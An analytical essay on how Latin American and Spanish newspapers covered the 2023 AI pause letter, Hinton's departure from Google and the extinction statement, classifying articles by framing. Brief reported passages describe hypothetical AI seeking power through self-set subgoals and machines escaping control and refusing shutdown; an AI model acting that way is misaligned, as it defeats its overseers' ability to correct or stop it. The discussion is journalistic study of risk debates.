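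Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, made a slightly different objection. They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs were all risks, "but not in the way the letter implies". Merely mentioning propaganda and employment therefore does not answer their objection that the letter describes those problems badly.

Nuria Oliver, scientific director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante, made the argument in El País on 3 May. *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (Oliver, 2023) has the longest list of present harms. Besides those already named, it includes discrimination, invasions of privacy, the carbon footprint of large models, subliminal manipulation, and systems that invent facts or break down when someone tries to deceive them. She also objected on practical grounds that "more powerful than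 GPT-4" was a vague limit, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 could do, and that six months seemed absurdly short for designing a system of governance, since the European Union had spent more than two years on its AI law.

Oliver described longtermist progress as trillions of digital "post-humans" living in a simulation and colonising space. Some longtermists have written about such futures, but the letter did not call for one, and a signatory worried about election propaganda need not believe in one. She also overstated her case when she wrote that the harms on her list were noticeably absent. The letter called for laboratories to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust, which addresses three of those harms, though it did not mention the poorly paid people who label data or carbon emissions.

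### "Temer o no temer"

Of the news articles, El Cronista's "Temer o no temer" ("To fear or not to fear") discussed the distraction argument at greatest length. It first ran in the business magazine Apertura. It describes ChatGPT as less than six months old, which dates it to between the letter and the end of May 2023.

The writer begins in Puerto Rico in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute invited AI specialists for a long weekend to set an agenda for the field. The meeting's open letter was mostly cheerful and suggested that ending disease and poverty was not unthinkable. Eight years later the same institute was warning of an out-of-control race. Anthony Aguirre, an institute officer who attended the meeting and helped to draft the recent letter, explained to the writer that in 2015 there were no giant companies competing with one another. The writer points out that nobody in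 Puerto Rico had written down the risk of corporate domination or industrial-scale disinformation. In the writer's account, people who had failed to foresee the troubles of 2023 were now asking the public to trust their view of a more distant future.

The critics said the institute did harm by focusing on the wrong worries. The writer supports them with a list of technologies that Silicon Valley had oversold, including virtual reality, voice assistants and blockchain. Promises to end poverty and warnings about the end of civilization both spread the idea that the industry is building something too powerful for ordinary people to understand. The article also partly adopts the hype reading, but its suspicion is directed at OpenAI rather than at the people who had asked it to stop. OpenAI justified its secrecy as caution, and the writer found it hard not to notice how well that caution suited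 its business. The writer ends more anxiously, saying that politicians had acted too late on social media and that the time to deal with AI seemed shorter than it had in 2015.

The article is probably a translation, though no English original has been found. It has no byline and no Argentine source, and every person it quotes works in North America. Some of the Spanish is also odd. In the article, after Meta had given researchers access to one of its models, the code "could quickly be discarded all over the web", which would make sense as a mistranslation of "dumped". If an American or British journalist wrote the article, Apertura's editors contributed only the decision to buy it and perhaps the title.

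### The defenders' reply

Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The letter's text partly supported him. The critics had written that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, yet they praised its proposal for watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media and quoted with approval its demand that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions. Those passages bear on two of the three harms the critics listed. The letter offered nothing on the third, the exploitation of workers and the taking of data.

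Dan Hendrycks, whose work was also cited, stood by the letter and defended paying attention to improbable events with devastating consequences. Bengio answered objections on his own website. He replied to the charge of science fiction that researchers had already documented harms, such as discrimination and bias, that regulation would reduce. He answered people who called the effort futile with the same comparison Osório had used against it, writing that efforts against climate change also seemed not to be working, but that this was no reason to give up, since every step in the right direction could help.

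The fullest defence of the letter in a Latin American newspaper was an article by the Spanish news agency EFE, which El Mercurio de Antofagasta (2023), a daily in northern Chile, published on 5 April. EFE interviewed Carles Sierra, who directs the AI institute of Spain's national research council, and Pablo Jarillo-Herrero of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both of whom had signed the letter. The article does not name Musk.

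Sierra said he was not a catastrophist, but he thought companies that had invested heavily in AI were competing carelessly for the largest share of the market. He said regulators take years to approve a medicine, after three phases of clinical trials, whereas AI companies were releasing new versions to everyone about once a month. He opposed a ban but wanted regulation and a worldwide code of ethics. Jarillo-Herrero was most concerned about disinformation, and also mentioned the stereotypes that AI systems learn from biased text. Like Bianchi, he brought up the nuclear bomb, but he drew a different lesson. He said building a bomb takes rare materials, while anyone with a few computers can use AI, so he thought governments should use the six months to understand it.

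Somebody seems to have shortened the Chilean version. Near the end, a remark about Stuart Russell is followed by a sentence about "the law" that will restrict facial recognition, although the article has not mentioned a law before. This is presumably the European Union's AI law, but readers in Antofagasta could not have known that from the article.

These interviews are a small test of the critics' claim that the letter distracted people from present problems. EFE's reporter used it to discuss false images, bias and personal data, and Primicias used it to discuss jobs and profit. In at least these two newsrooms, a letter about risks to civilization led to articles about present problems. The critics have a better case on the harms furthest from the reader, since neither article mentions the workers who filter violent material for a chatbot or the artists whose work was used to train it.

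### Sorting the articles

The table applies the four treatments to 15 articles.

| Article | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Latina (Reuters) | Relay | Every claim has an owner, though the only outside expert supports the letter |
| MercoPress | Relay | Attributes the fears to the signatories and Altman |
| La Verdad de Monagas | Relay | Attributes the fears to the same people |
| El Cronista, on Musk | Relay | The alarming phrases are Musk's or the letter's |
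| El Cronista, on ChatGPT | Alarm | A subheading states the danger to humanity as fact |
| Costa | Alarm | The headline has a frightening quotation that the article does not support |
| Primicias | Alarm | The headline presents five threats as real |
| El Mercurio de Antofagasta (EFE) | Alarm | The opening calls the pace of AI worrying and says people must rethink it |
| Crusoé | Alarm, mild | The magazine demands immediate regulation, and its one expert favours a pause |
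| La Voz | Alarm, conditional | The editorial warns of grave danger if people misuse the tools |
| Nakagawa | Alarm | The reporter endorses a prediction of extinction |
| El Cronista, "Temer o no temer" | Distraction, with some hype | The writer backs the critics and notes OpenAI's commercial interest |
| Gebru and colleagues, in translation | Distraction | The opinion is the authors' own |
| Oliver | Distraction | The opinion is the columnist's own |
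| Romani | None of the four | The specialists doubt the pause and do not dispute the danger |

The 15 are not a random sample, and several depend on the same agencies, so the totals are weak evidence about the region's press as a whole. They still show more alarm than the earlier Argentine figures would suggest, though most of it is modest. Only Nakagawa told readers to expect extinction. Primicias, Crusoé, La Voz and EFE worried mainly about false information, work and the lack of rules, which are close to the subjects the critics wanted the press to cover.

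All three pieces making the distraction argument came from abroad, if "Temer o no temer" is a translation. No local reporter made that argument unaided. No one in the table treated the pause letter chiefly as a commercial manoeuvre either, although the accusation was already circulating. On 31 March Tegmark told Reuters he had seen people say Musk was trying to slow down the competition, and that he found it "quite hilarious".

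## 1 to 29 May 2023: Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's departure was a simpler story than the pause letter because it involved one man, one employer and one long interview. He gave that interview to the New York Times, so Latin American newsrooms mostly had to report his words second-hand.

The articles compared here include none from Folha, Clarín or La Nación, though these papers may still have covered the news. The closest substitute for Clarín's coverage comes from two other parts of its media group.

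### From New York to Córdoba

An article in La Voz, the group's newspaper in Córdoba, credits the group's news channel, TN, with gathering some of Hinton's statements. The story therefore went from the New York Times to TN and then to La Voz. TN's text is missing, so either TN or La Voz could have introduced any differences between the New York Times article and the one in La Voz.

La Voz kept much of the interview, including Hinton's remark about bad actors, his fear that false photographs, videos and texts would flood the internet, and his admission that he had once thought it would take 30 to 50 years for machines to become smarter than people. It also kept the caveat that many experts, including Hinton's own students and colleagues, considered the threat hypothetical.

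La Voz did not mention that part of Hinton regretted his life's work, that he worried about jobs and weapons, or that he had not signed the pause letter. Hinton had told Metz that the systems might outdo the brain in some respects, but La Voz reported that they "can be superior to human intelligence". He had also suggested comparing AI five years earlier with AI now and projecting the difference forward, and he called the result scary. El Cronista translated this remark closely. La Voz reported him as finding it "terrifying" to think what could happen in the next five years, a time frame he had not set.

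The additions were all about Google. La Voz opened by saying that Hinton had resigned shortly after the launch of Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT, and had said publicly that he was unhappy with the company's ethical standards. Further down, it reported that other employees had raised similar concerns, and that people at Google had said Bard could "cause injuries and deaths". It did not identify these people or explain how Bard could cause such harm.

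Some of this had a basis in the interview. Hinton thought Google had looked after the technology properly until the previous year, when competition from Microsoft drew it into a race. But he was describing the pressure on the company, and La Voz presented that pressure as his reason for leaving.

### The agency report

La Voz also ran a Spanish version of an Associated Press (AP) report, which Fortune published in English on 4 May as *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023). The report hardly mentions Google. Its main source is an interview with MIT Technology Review, and most of it explains why Hinton had changed his mind about machine intelligence.

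Hinton began by comparing the human brain with the technology behind ChatGPT. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, while the technology had at most a trillion connections. Yet he said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He reasoned that if it could store so much more in a hundredth of the connections, it might have a much better way of learning than the brain.

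He also disputed the old view that artificial networks learn slowly. Training takes a lot of data and energy, but he argued that a trained system can learn something new very quickly, and that systems can share what they learn almost instantly. El Cronista quoted a clearer explanation of this sharing that Hinton had given the BBC. He said a company can run many copies of the same model, each copy can learn something different, and all of them can then use what any one has learned.

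The point about copying is the stronger of the two, because people cannot do it. The argument from size is open to the objection that GPT-4 might hold more knowledge only because it was trained on more text. Hinton himself told El País that models like ChatGPT could process thousands of times more data than any person.

The Spanish text also has an error that makes the comparison hard to follow. It puts the number of connections in ChatGPT's technology at "between 500,000 and a trillion", evidently because somebody dropped the word for "millions" after the first number.

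A subheading in capital letters says AI is probably already more intelligent than we are. But in the interview quoted a few paragraphs earlier, Hinton says the systems are "very close" to being more intelligent than us. He had told the BBC that, as far as he could tell, they were not yet more intelligent than people. The subheading makes a stronger claim than Hinton did in those interviews.

AP was more sceptical than Hinton about remedies. He suggested an agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, but the agency pointed out that the convention had not prevented what investigators considered probable chlorine and sarin attacks by the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. However, AP quoted nobody who doubted the danger itself, and it didn't mention that Hinton's colleagues disagreed with him, as La Voz's other article had. Readers in Córdoba could find Hinton described as unhappy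 with his employer in that article and as frightened by his own invention in AP's.

### Did he leave to criticise Google?

On 1 May Hinton tweeted a correction, objecting that Metz's article "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". The fashion magazine Hypebeast printed the tweet in full in *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), along with a statement from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, that the company remained committed to a responsible approach.

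Five articles show how unevenly the correction travelled.

| Article | Reason given for leaving | Hinton's defence of Google | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Voz, crediting TN | To warn of the risks, after unhappiness with Google's ethics | Missing | Relay |
| La Voz, from AP | To share his fears about AI | Missing | Alarm |
| OnCuba News, from AP | To speak freely | Included | Relay |
| Primicias | To speak freely without harming Google | Included | Relay |
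| El Cronista, on three dangers | To warn of the risks | Missing | Alarm, mild |

The first agency reports covered this better than the retellings of the interview did. Reuters put Hinton's tweet in its second sentence, as Inquirer's *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023) shows. The Spanish agency EFE also included the tweet in its version, which appears in ALnavío's *Las sombrías alertas de Geoffrey Hinton el padrino de la inteligencia artificial*. Editors who worked from the New York Times article had to notice the correction themselves, but the wire copy already contained it.

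Primicias' *Por qué renunció el 'padrino' de la inteligencia artificial de Google* ("Why the 'godfather' of Google's artificial intelligence resigned") probably drew on Reuters. The Ecuadorian site reported Hinton's denial but ended by saying that Google had not responded, although Dean had. To illustrate Hinton's worry about convincing fakes, it added a recent AI image of an old eruption of Cotopaxi, a volcano in Ecuador. This is the only local example in the five articles.

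El Cronista went furthest in the opposite direction, presenting Hinton's departure as both an alarm about AI and a quarrel with Google. Its headline, *Un gurú de la inteligencia artificial harto de Google renunció*, describes him as a guru "fed up with Google", and the rest of the headline, preserved in the web address, says he warned of a "catastrophic" danger to civilization. El Cronista adds, without attribution, that his technology "today threatens to change the world as we know it".

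The same newspaper published a profile syndicated from the Financial Times that gives almost the opposite picture of him. *Para el padrino de la IA los humanos podrían ser una fase* opens in 2018, when Hinton objected to Google's work with the United States military. More than 4,000 colleagues signed an open letter, but Hinton did not sign it and instead spoke privately to Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder. The profile presents this as evidence of his loyalty. The episode also makes his explanation for not signing the pause letter easier to believe, since he had avoided public protest before.

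### El País and its own interview

El País relied on the New York Times at first, then interviewed Hinton itself by video call and published the result in Spanish on 7 May. Fox Business' *Hinton issues another AI warning*, an American report on the interview, quotes him calling the pause letter "completely naive". The best he could recommend was that many very intelligent people work out how to contain the dangers. He wanted as much effort to go into safety as into development, but said "I don't know" when it came to achieving this under capitalism.

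Some of the earlier coverage had given a different impression. On 2 May the Portuguese service of Deutsche Welle (2023), which the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos reprinted in Brazil the next day, reported that Hinton "defends a pause" in development. EFE linked him with the other public figures who had asked for one. Both reports had some basis, because he had told Metz that companies should not scale up the technology further until they understood whether they could control it. He could want companies to hold back and still think that an open letter would not make them do it. But a reader who saw only the first week's reports would have counted him as a supporter of the March campaign.

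In the interview, Hinton also gave the clearest explanation of how a machine might become dangerous without anyone intending it. Evolution gave human beings built-in goals, such as avoiding injury, eating and reproducing. People build artificial systems, so those systems need not have any built-in goals. The difficulty, which researchers call the alignment problem, is making sure that the goals they do get are good for us. Hinton expected some governments to want robot soldiers and to let the machines set their own intermediate goals, because that is more efficient. An intelligent machine would soon notice that having more power makes almost any goal easier to achieve.

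Hinton guessed, without much confidence, that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years. He thought governments should require labels on fake images, but he doubted that the American political system, which could not keep assault rifles away from teenagers, could handle a much harder problem.

The Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (IHU) appears to have published the full El País interview for Brazilian readers. IHU's *Os principais criadores da IA alertam para o perigo de extinção* quotes the passage on evolution and lists an interview in Portuguese whose title matches El País's. It is unclear whether the editors of El País's Mexican, Colombian or other American pages gave the original any prominence. Because the interview came from the Spanish newsroom, it is weak evidence about journalism in Latin America, though it shows what material those editors had available.

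### The scientist and the letter

If journalists found Hinton more credible than the pause letter, they might dwell on his qualifications, contrast him with Musk, or spare him the objections raised against the letter.

The papers dwelt on Hinton's qualifications, whereas the April reports had introduced Musk by his fame. La Voz explained that the Turing Award is known as the Nobel of computing, and El Cronista began its account of the three dangers with Hinton's student days in Edinburgh in 1972.

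The contrast with Musk is harder to find. AP drew it in the English original of the report that OnCuba used, which The Christian Science Monitor published in the United States as *Heed the warning signs?*. It opened by saying that sounding the alarm about AI had become "a popular pastime" for figures as varied as Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, and then distinguished their concerns from those of insiders in AI research. OnCuba's version dropped that opening, so its readers did not see the plainest statement that a researcher's warning deserved more attention.

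Most outlets linked Hinton's warnings to the letter. Primicias wrote that AI "keeps adding adversaries" and presented Hinton as the latest, although he called it "a fantastic technology" in El País and praised its use in medicine and flood forecasting. The AP report in La Voz mentioned the letter to show that he was not alone, but described its signatories as "more than 1,000 scientists", leaving out Musk and the other businesspeople. El Cronista seems to have attributed the letter's words to Hinton. Metz had written that the signatories warned of "profound risks" after OpenAI released a new version of its system, but in El Cronista, Hinton recognises the "profound risks" after the release.

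In these cases the letter gained as much from Hinton as he did from it.

None of the five articles in the table quotes anyone saying Hinton was wrong, whereas within a day Estadão had found three professors who doubted the pause. The difference may come from what was being reported rather than from deference to Hinton. The letter demanded something specific that people could call unworkable, while Hinton mostly described dangers, and a short retelling of an interview rarely has a second source. El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (2026) recalled that some people had thought his reaction exaggerated, so he did have doubters who did not appear in these reports.

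One of the doubters was Enrique Dans, a Spanish business professor and technology commentator. In *Geoffrey Hinton y los peligros de la tecnología*, Dans (2023) complained that many people were using the resignation, as they had used the open letter, to demonise everything built on machine learning. He repeated his claim from a month earlier that technology is inevitable, so Hinton's credentials had plainly not changed his answer. Hinton had half conceded that claim, since he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work if he had not. But even if somebody was bound to build these systems, it does not follow that they had to release them so quickly or without rules.

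The limited evidence suggests that journalists gave Hinton more respect than they had given Musk, but did not treat his warning as a different kind of claim.

### Dangers now and later

OnCuba News, a site for Cubans on the island and abroad, gave the fullest account of the disagreement about which dangers matter most. Following AP, it contrasted hypothetical threats to human existence from machines that outsmart people with the harm that automated systems already used by companies and governments can do. It then cited two Americans concerned about existing systems. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until February, welcomed the chance for a conversation no longer confined to experts and developers. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, wanted people to ask whose needs were at the centre of the discussion. She said existing harms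 fell unevenly and made inequality worse.

The article ends with West, who makes a mild version of the distraction argument from April. It is still relay, because the writer attributes every view and also reports that Bengio had signed the pause letter while LeCun was more optimistic. AP chose the speakers, but OnCuba kept both women when it could have stopped after Hinton.

The other outlets mixed the two kinds of danger without noting the difference. El Cronista used separate subheadings for three possible consequences: false content, machines that replace people, and "killer robots". This gave them equal weight, although false content already existed, replacement was something workers feared, and killer robots were a battlefield danger. Metz had given some background on the robots by reporting that Hinton left an American university in the 1980s because he did not want to take money from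 the Pentagon. Without that background, the robots seem like science fiction.

A summary for students and researchers at the National Autonomous University of Mexico kept that background. In *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, a note dated 24 May, Carmona (2023) retold the New York Times article at length and then gave an interpretation that none of the news reports had offered. In Carmona's view, Hinton had confirmed that the large technology companies were speeding up the AI race in order to protect their capital and secure their dominance. Carmona wrote that they were seeking profit from something that might undermine their own survival, wear down the workforce and even harm humanity.

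Carmona wrote about corporate greed from a somewhat Marxist angle, but was alarmed by AI and did not dismiss the warning as hype. Carmona thought the companies were causing a real danger, not that they gained from the warning. Suspicion of Silicon Valley could therefore make a writer more frightened of AI as well as less.

### The Spanish press in the same weeks

The best source of counts for this period is a study of the press in Spain. González-Arias and López-García collected 912 articles that mentioned AI, published in 12 Spanish newspapers between 23 April and 23 May 2023. Those dates include Hinton's resignation and the interview in El País but end a week before the extinction statement. Only 36 of the articles came from El País. Because the study covers only Spain, it offers a comparison for Latin American coverage but does not measure it.

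The researchers wanted to know how newspapers handled ethical concerns. They used a program based on OpenAI's technology to attach thousands of subject labels to passages in the articles. They selected the passages whose labels included "ethics" or a variant, checked them by hand, and kept 344. They sorted these into 14 themes and noted who was speaking.

The most common themes were the risk that AI would destroy humanity and the need for ethical standards, at 11.5% each, followed by malicious use at 10.1%. The figure for destruction is a share of the ethical debate, not of all coverage, and amounts to about 40 passages from a month of journalism. The software could have missed an article that predicted disaster without using moral vocabulary.

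The theme is also broader than its name. It covers autonomous weapons and the technological rivalry between the United States and China, and one of the passages illustrating it is about the fear that visiting Chinese scientists might be spies. It also includes Hinton's remark to El País that digital intelligence could be better than biological intelligence. The share of passages about human extinction is therefore lower than 11.5%.

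Experts and scientists accounted for a third of the voices in the coverage, the newspapers and their own writers for 22.3%, and representatives of technology companies for 20.3%. Civil society groups accounted for only 1.5%.

| Speaker | Share of that speaker's passages about the destruction of humanity |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | 25.7% |
| Newspapers and their writers | 10.1% |
| Experts and scientists | 6.4% |

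These percentages imply that nearly half of all the passages on destruction came from people at the companies. That share depends heavily on whether the coders counted Hinton, a Google vice-president until the start of May, as a scientist or as a company source. But he can hardly account for the whole difference. In their own voice, newspapers were more concerned with fraud, disinformation and other malicious uses, which made up 19% of their passages.

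This is consistent with the Argentine figures from before the letter, which suggested that coverage might become more pessimistic simply because newspapers kept quoting the same businesspeople. The Spanish study shows that this could happen in a comparable press, but it does not prove that it happened in Buenos Aires, where nobody has made the same count.

Traditional newspapers, which began in print, devoted 15.3% of their passages on ethics to the destruction of humanity, twice the share in online-only newspapers. The researchers suggest that traditional newspapers favour large, dramatic subjects. These newspapers also quoted more scientists, so a lack of expertise does not explain their gloomier coverage.

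Spanish readers could also find the view that the warnings were hype. On 7 May, the day El País published its interview, El Mundo quoted a speaker who said that the people trying to control the power AI creates "also create the fear" of it. This was more than three weeks before company heads signed the extinction statement. The researchers placed such remarks under the responsibility of technology companies, a theme that made up 8.8% of the total but also included complaints about haste and addictive design.

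## 30 May to 30 June 2023: the extinction statement

On 30 May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, giving people who suspected that the warnings served business interests more reason for suspicion. The pause letter had called for such companies to stop part of their work, but the one-sentence statement contained no specific request of them. Journalists could easily have asked what the companies stood to gain, but four reports that reached Latin American readers hardly raised the question.

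The four articles compared are El Cronista's translation of a Financial Times article, a Primicias story based on news agency material, a report in the Mexican newspaper Plaza de Armas, and an El País article that IHU republished in Portuguese. The comparison includes no reports from Folha, Clarín or La Nación, so it cannot show how those papers presented the sentence.

### Scientists or company heads

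The Center for AI Safety put scientists first in its press release. It used the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn", named Hinton and Bengio before any company head, and described a coalition that also included philosophers, legal scholars, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists. In the New York Times, Roose began with "industry leaders" warning about the technology they were building. The Latin American reports are closer to Roose's version. They name company heads first and Hinton and Bengio later, if at all, and none mentions the philosophers or the physicists.

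Primicias' headline, *Creador del ChatGPT dice que la inteligencia artificial es un riesgo* ("Creator of ChatGPT says artificial intelligence is a risk"), mentioned only Altman, and not by name. That makes sense for readers who knew ChatGPT but not him, but it makes a joint statement by more than 350 people look like one person's admission. The article also misreports the statement as saying that AI itself should be "a global priority", when the signatories meant reducing the risk from it. The line could therefore be read as a call to promote AI.

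The same article contains the only sceptical sentence in the four reports. The writer observes that the industry's experts invest and attract billions of dollars in AI while declaring themselves, in public, intimidated by it. The writer quotes nobody on this point and then turns to the pause letter. The words "in public" hint that the fear may be insincere, but one hint is not enough to make the article a hype reading. An agency probably wrote the sentence and Primicias kept it.

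El Cronista, an Argentine paper, named no signatory in its headline. It translated its article from a British paper, which had taken its Hendrycks quotation from an American one. The article lists more corporate signatories than the others do, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who by then ran the start-up Inflection AI. The writer recalls that critics of the March letter included researchers whose work it cited, but nobody in the article criticises the new statement.

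The headline in Plaza de Armas names nobody either. The report wrongly dates the launch of ChatGPT to November 2023, five months after the report itself appeared. It notes that Musk had not signed, and calls the March letter "apocalyptic in tone" but does not describe the extinction statement that way. It also introduces Hinton and Bengio as two of the three researchers who won the 2018 Turing Award. It does not name the third, LeCun, a critic whose absence from the list of signatories Roose had pointed out.

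El País gave the most alarming version. The headline attributes the warning to AI's "main creators". In the text that IHU published, the first sentence states that AI represents a "risk of extinction", and only the second attributes this to the signatories. The reporter adds that Hinton left Google because he believed the technology could end civilization within years. But the estimate Hinton gives further down is for AI surpassing human intelligence, not for the end of civilization.

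IHU's Portuguese reads like a machine translation, probably via English, because "high-ranking executives" has become something like "high executives of classification". The report includes no critics, but several appear among the dozens of other AI articles that IHU lists below it. One article calls ChatGPT theft in its title. In another, an essay translated from the Guardian on 11 May, the writer Naomi Klein (2023) accuses technology chiefs of deluding themselves about AI's benefits.

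None of the four headlines suggested that the warning might be marketing, as the Los Angeles Times had in its web address.

### Doubts about the danger itself

AFP did consult sceptics, in an explainer that the Colombian station Radiónica put on its website. Boyle's *¿La inteligencia artificial podría acabar con la humanidad?* ("Could artificial intelligence end humanity?") goes through the main scenarios. The page is undated but seems to be from mid-2023.

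Most of the scenarios start with machines surpassing human abilities, escaping control and refusing to let anyone switch them off. Kerstin Dautenhahn, a roboticist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, thought AI was unlikely to give machines a desire to kill everyone, although programmers could make robots do bad things. Boyle thought it less far-fetched that people would use AI to make weapons. In one experiment, scientists who normally used AI to look for medicines adjusted their system to look for harmful molecules, and it produced 40,000 potential poisons in under six hours.

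Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin accepted that somebody might find a faster way to spread a poison such as anthrax. She called this a horrible weapon but "not an existential threat". The statement was about extinction, and a weapon can kill a great many people without coming close to that. Her argument is less reassuring about new viruses, which Boyle raises in the same passage, because they can spread by themselves. Neither expert accused anybody of marketing.

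An earlier list of warnings in El Cronista, written in May before the statement appeared, starts from a similar doubt. Juan Graña, a data analyst, had told CNN en Español that the alarms fell into two groups. Some people predicted the destruction of humanity, while the "more realistic" ones warned about lost jobs and disinformation. The writer then devotes most of the article to the first group:

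- Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google dismissed after he claimed that its LaMDA language model was becoming conscious
- the signatories of the pause letter
- the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thought humanity might not survive AI
- Hinton

The article includes an objection only to Lemoine, from specialists who said the system was nowhere near consciousness. It does not challenge Harari's claim that AI could already make decisions about its own use. Although the article is meant to collect the arguments against AI, it reports them carelessly. It wrongly dates the pause letter to February and describes it as a request to stop using AI. It also reports that Hinton warned that AI would no longer be able to know what is true, when he was worried that people would not be able to.

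*La inteligencia artificial según la incomprensión humana*, a La Nación magazine column of 7 May, had already dismissed such fears as the "natural stupidity" with which people greet every technology once it becomes common.

### Altman in Rio de Janeiro

Less than two weeks before he signed the statement, Altman was in Brazil promoting AI. He had left for Rio de Janeiro the day after his Senate testimony, on a 16-city tour. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (2023) describes admirers in London asking him for selfies and business advice, and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying it had been like this almost everywhere.

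Altman's host in Rio was the Lemann Foundation, a Brazilian philanthropy that works mainly in education. The foundation's own account, Cintra's *Five Highlights from the Meeting with Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI*, reports that he called AI an "unstoppable revolution" and expected society to have perhaps ten years to adapt, compared with generations for earlier revolutions. He admitted that many jobs would disappear and favoured an international system of regulation. He said that releasing ChatGPT had a downside, but that nobody could work out in isolation how to make AI safe. He also promised "astounding" results from AI tutors.

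He told the audience at the Museum of Tomorrow in Rio that the world would have artificial general intelligence, meaning systems roughly as capable as people across most tasks, and that humans would "still be in complete control". This is hard to reconcile with his signing the extinction statement later that month. A person can expect things to go well and still think a small chance of catastrophe deserves urgent attention, but in Cintra's account he made his prediction without mentioning any such chance. Cintra wrote the following week, before the statement was published, and so could not have pointed out the apparent contradiction.

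Curto News' *Creator of ChatGPT travels the world to defend AI* was more critical. The Brazilian site called Altman's tour a "seduction campaign", or charm offensive, and dated its start to the Senate hearing, where he had asked for regulation. The writer therefore treats his warnings about AI and his promotion of it as parts of the same campaign. In Rio, according to Curto News, Altman defended regulation, said he hoped ChatGPT would bring real scientific progress, and accepted the keys to the city from an enthusiastic mayor, Eduardo Paes. The criticism in the article comes from other stops, with a student in London objecting to "Silicon Valley billionaires with messiah complexes" and the writer recalling OpenAI's use of cheap African labour when Altman reaches Nigeria.

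The article covers so many countries that it probably began as news agency copy. According to a note at the end, AI tools generated part of the text. Neither account comes from a large Brazilian newspaper, and it is unclear whether Folha, O Globo or Estadão asked Altman how he could sell AI and warn about it in the same month.

### The hype argument

The argument begins with the fact, which nobody seriously disputes, that five of the signatories had a commercial interest in how the public saw AI. Three ran companies that sold it or hoped to, and two held senior posts at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

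Calling a product powerful enough to threaten civilization also implies that it is extraordinarily capable, and investors and governments may pay more attention to that than to the danger. The warning could therefore work as advertising, even though companies rarely promote products by describing their dangers. The signatories were mostly worried about future systems, so a customer could be impressed by where the technology was heading and still feel safe using the current chatbot.

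The last step concerns Altman's request to Congress for a system of licences. A rich company can afford a licence more easily than a start-up or a university can, and if it helps to write the conditions, it can propose ones it already meets. Days before the statement, Curto News reported his warning that OpenAI might "cease to operate" in the European Union if EU rules were too strict. The warning gave critics another argument, because it makes him look like a man who wants regulation only when he can shape it. But he may simply have thought the European draft was bad, and he told Time that there were technical limits to what his company could do to comply.

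The step about regulation is the weakest as a criticism of the extinction statement, because the statement contained no request for a licence, agency or law. That step relies on what Altman said elsewhere, and many other signatories had not requested any such measure.

If profit explains why Altman signed the statement, it could equally explain why Meta's leaders did not. In El Cronista's *Temer o no temer*, Joelle Pineau, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, found it puzzling that the people who called AI very dangerous were the ones holding the information. This is a fair complaint about OpenAI's secrecy, but Meta had given outside researchers access to one of its models, and strict rules on sharing would have hurt the company.

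### The reply

The simplest reply is that many signatories had no AI product to sell. Hinton had left his job at Google, and the philosophers, physicists and pandemic scientists who signed were not competing with AI companies. An alarming subject can bring academics grants and attention, but most of them would gain nothing from rules that shut out OpenAI's rivals. A critic can still make the narrower accusation that company heads used the academics' fears for their own ends, but would then be conceding that those fears were sincere.

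The other reply is that a claim can be true even if the speaker has an interest in making it. A drug company may warn about a side effect mainly to avoid being sued, but the side effect is still real. The speaker's interest is a reason to check the claim by other means. In this case, though, readers had little to check, because the statement gave no evidence or reasoning and relied on the standing of the people who signed it. It was therefore reasonable to ask about their motives.

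The four news reports left out the philosophers and physicists, which made the statement look more like a company project than it was. The reporters did not make the accusation themselves, but their readers would have struggled to make the first reply to it.

### Who made the argument in Latin America

The clearest interpretation of the statement as hype came from three researchers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. On 30 June, Bruno, Pereira and Faltay (2023) published *Inteligência artificial e saúde* ("Artificial intelligence and health"), a short commentary in a journal of Fiocruz, Brazil's public health research foundation. They wrote that predictions of immortality and of extinction were spreading together, and that the industry's funders were cynically profiting from many of them. In a footnote, they called the extinction statement the most blatant example and named Altman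 and Bill Gates among its signatories.

They also made the distraction argument, pointing to harms that already fell mainly on people who were Black, poor or living on the edges of cities. Most of their cases came from medicine. An American system for managing care wrongly rated white patients as needing more help than equally ill Black patients. The Argentine province of Salta agreed with Microsoft to develop software that would estimate how likely girls in vulnerable communities were to become pregnant.

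The cases are specific and well chosen, and Bruno and colleagues are much more convincing on them than on extinction, which they call implausible without explaining why. "Cynically" is a claim about motive, and they support it only by pointing, in a footnote, to the list of signatories, which they acknowledge included researchers. Their argument is local, but some of its support comes from abroad. For the claim about distraction, they cite an Atlantic article of 2 June that called AI doomerism "a decoy", as well as a January article in Folha by Luca Belli and Nina da Hora.

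On 22 June, *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'* (Sánchez, 2023), from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, summarised the Spanish version of Roose's article. Sánchez asked why the industry's leaders did not stop if they really feared AI, and wondered whether greed kept them in the race. The Brazilian professors whom Estadão consulted in March had suggested that each company continues because it expects its rivals to do so, which is compatible with sincere fear. Sánchez doubted the leaders' good faith but did not call the warning a sales device. He wanted precise analysis in place of fear, and his own list of dangers ranges from false information that sets off a financial crisis to the still remote possibility of self-aware machines seizing weapons.

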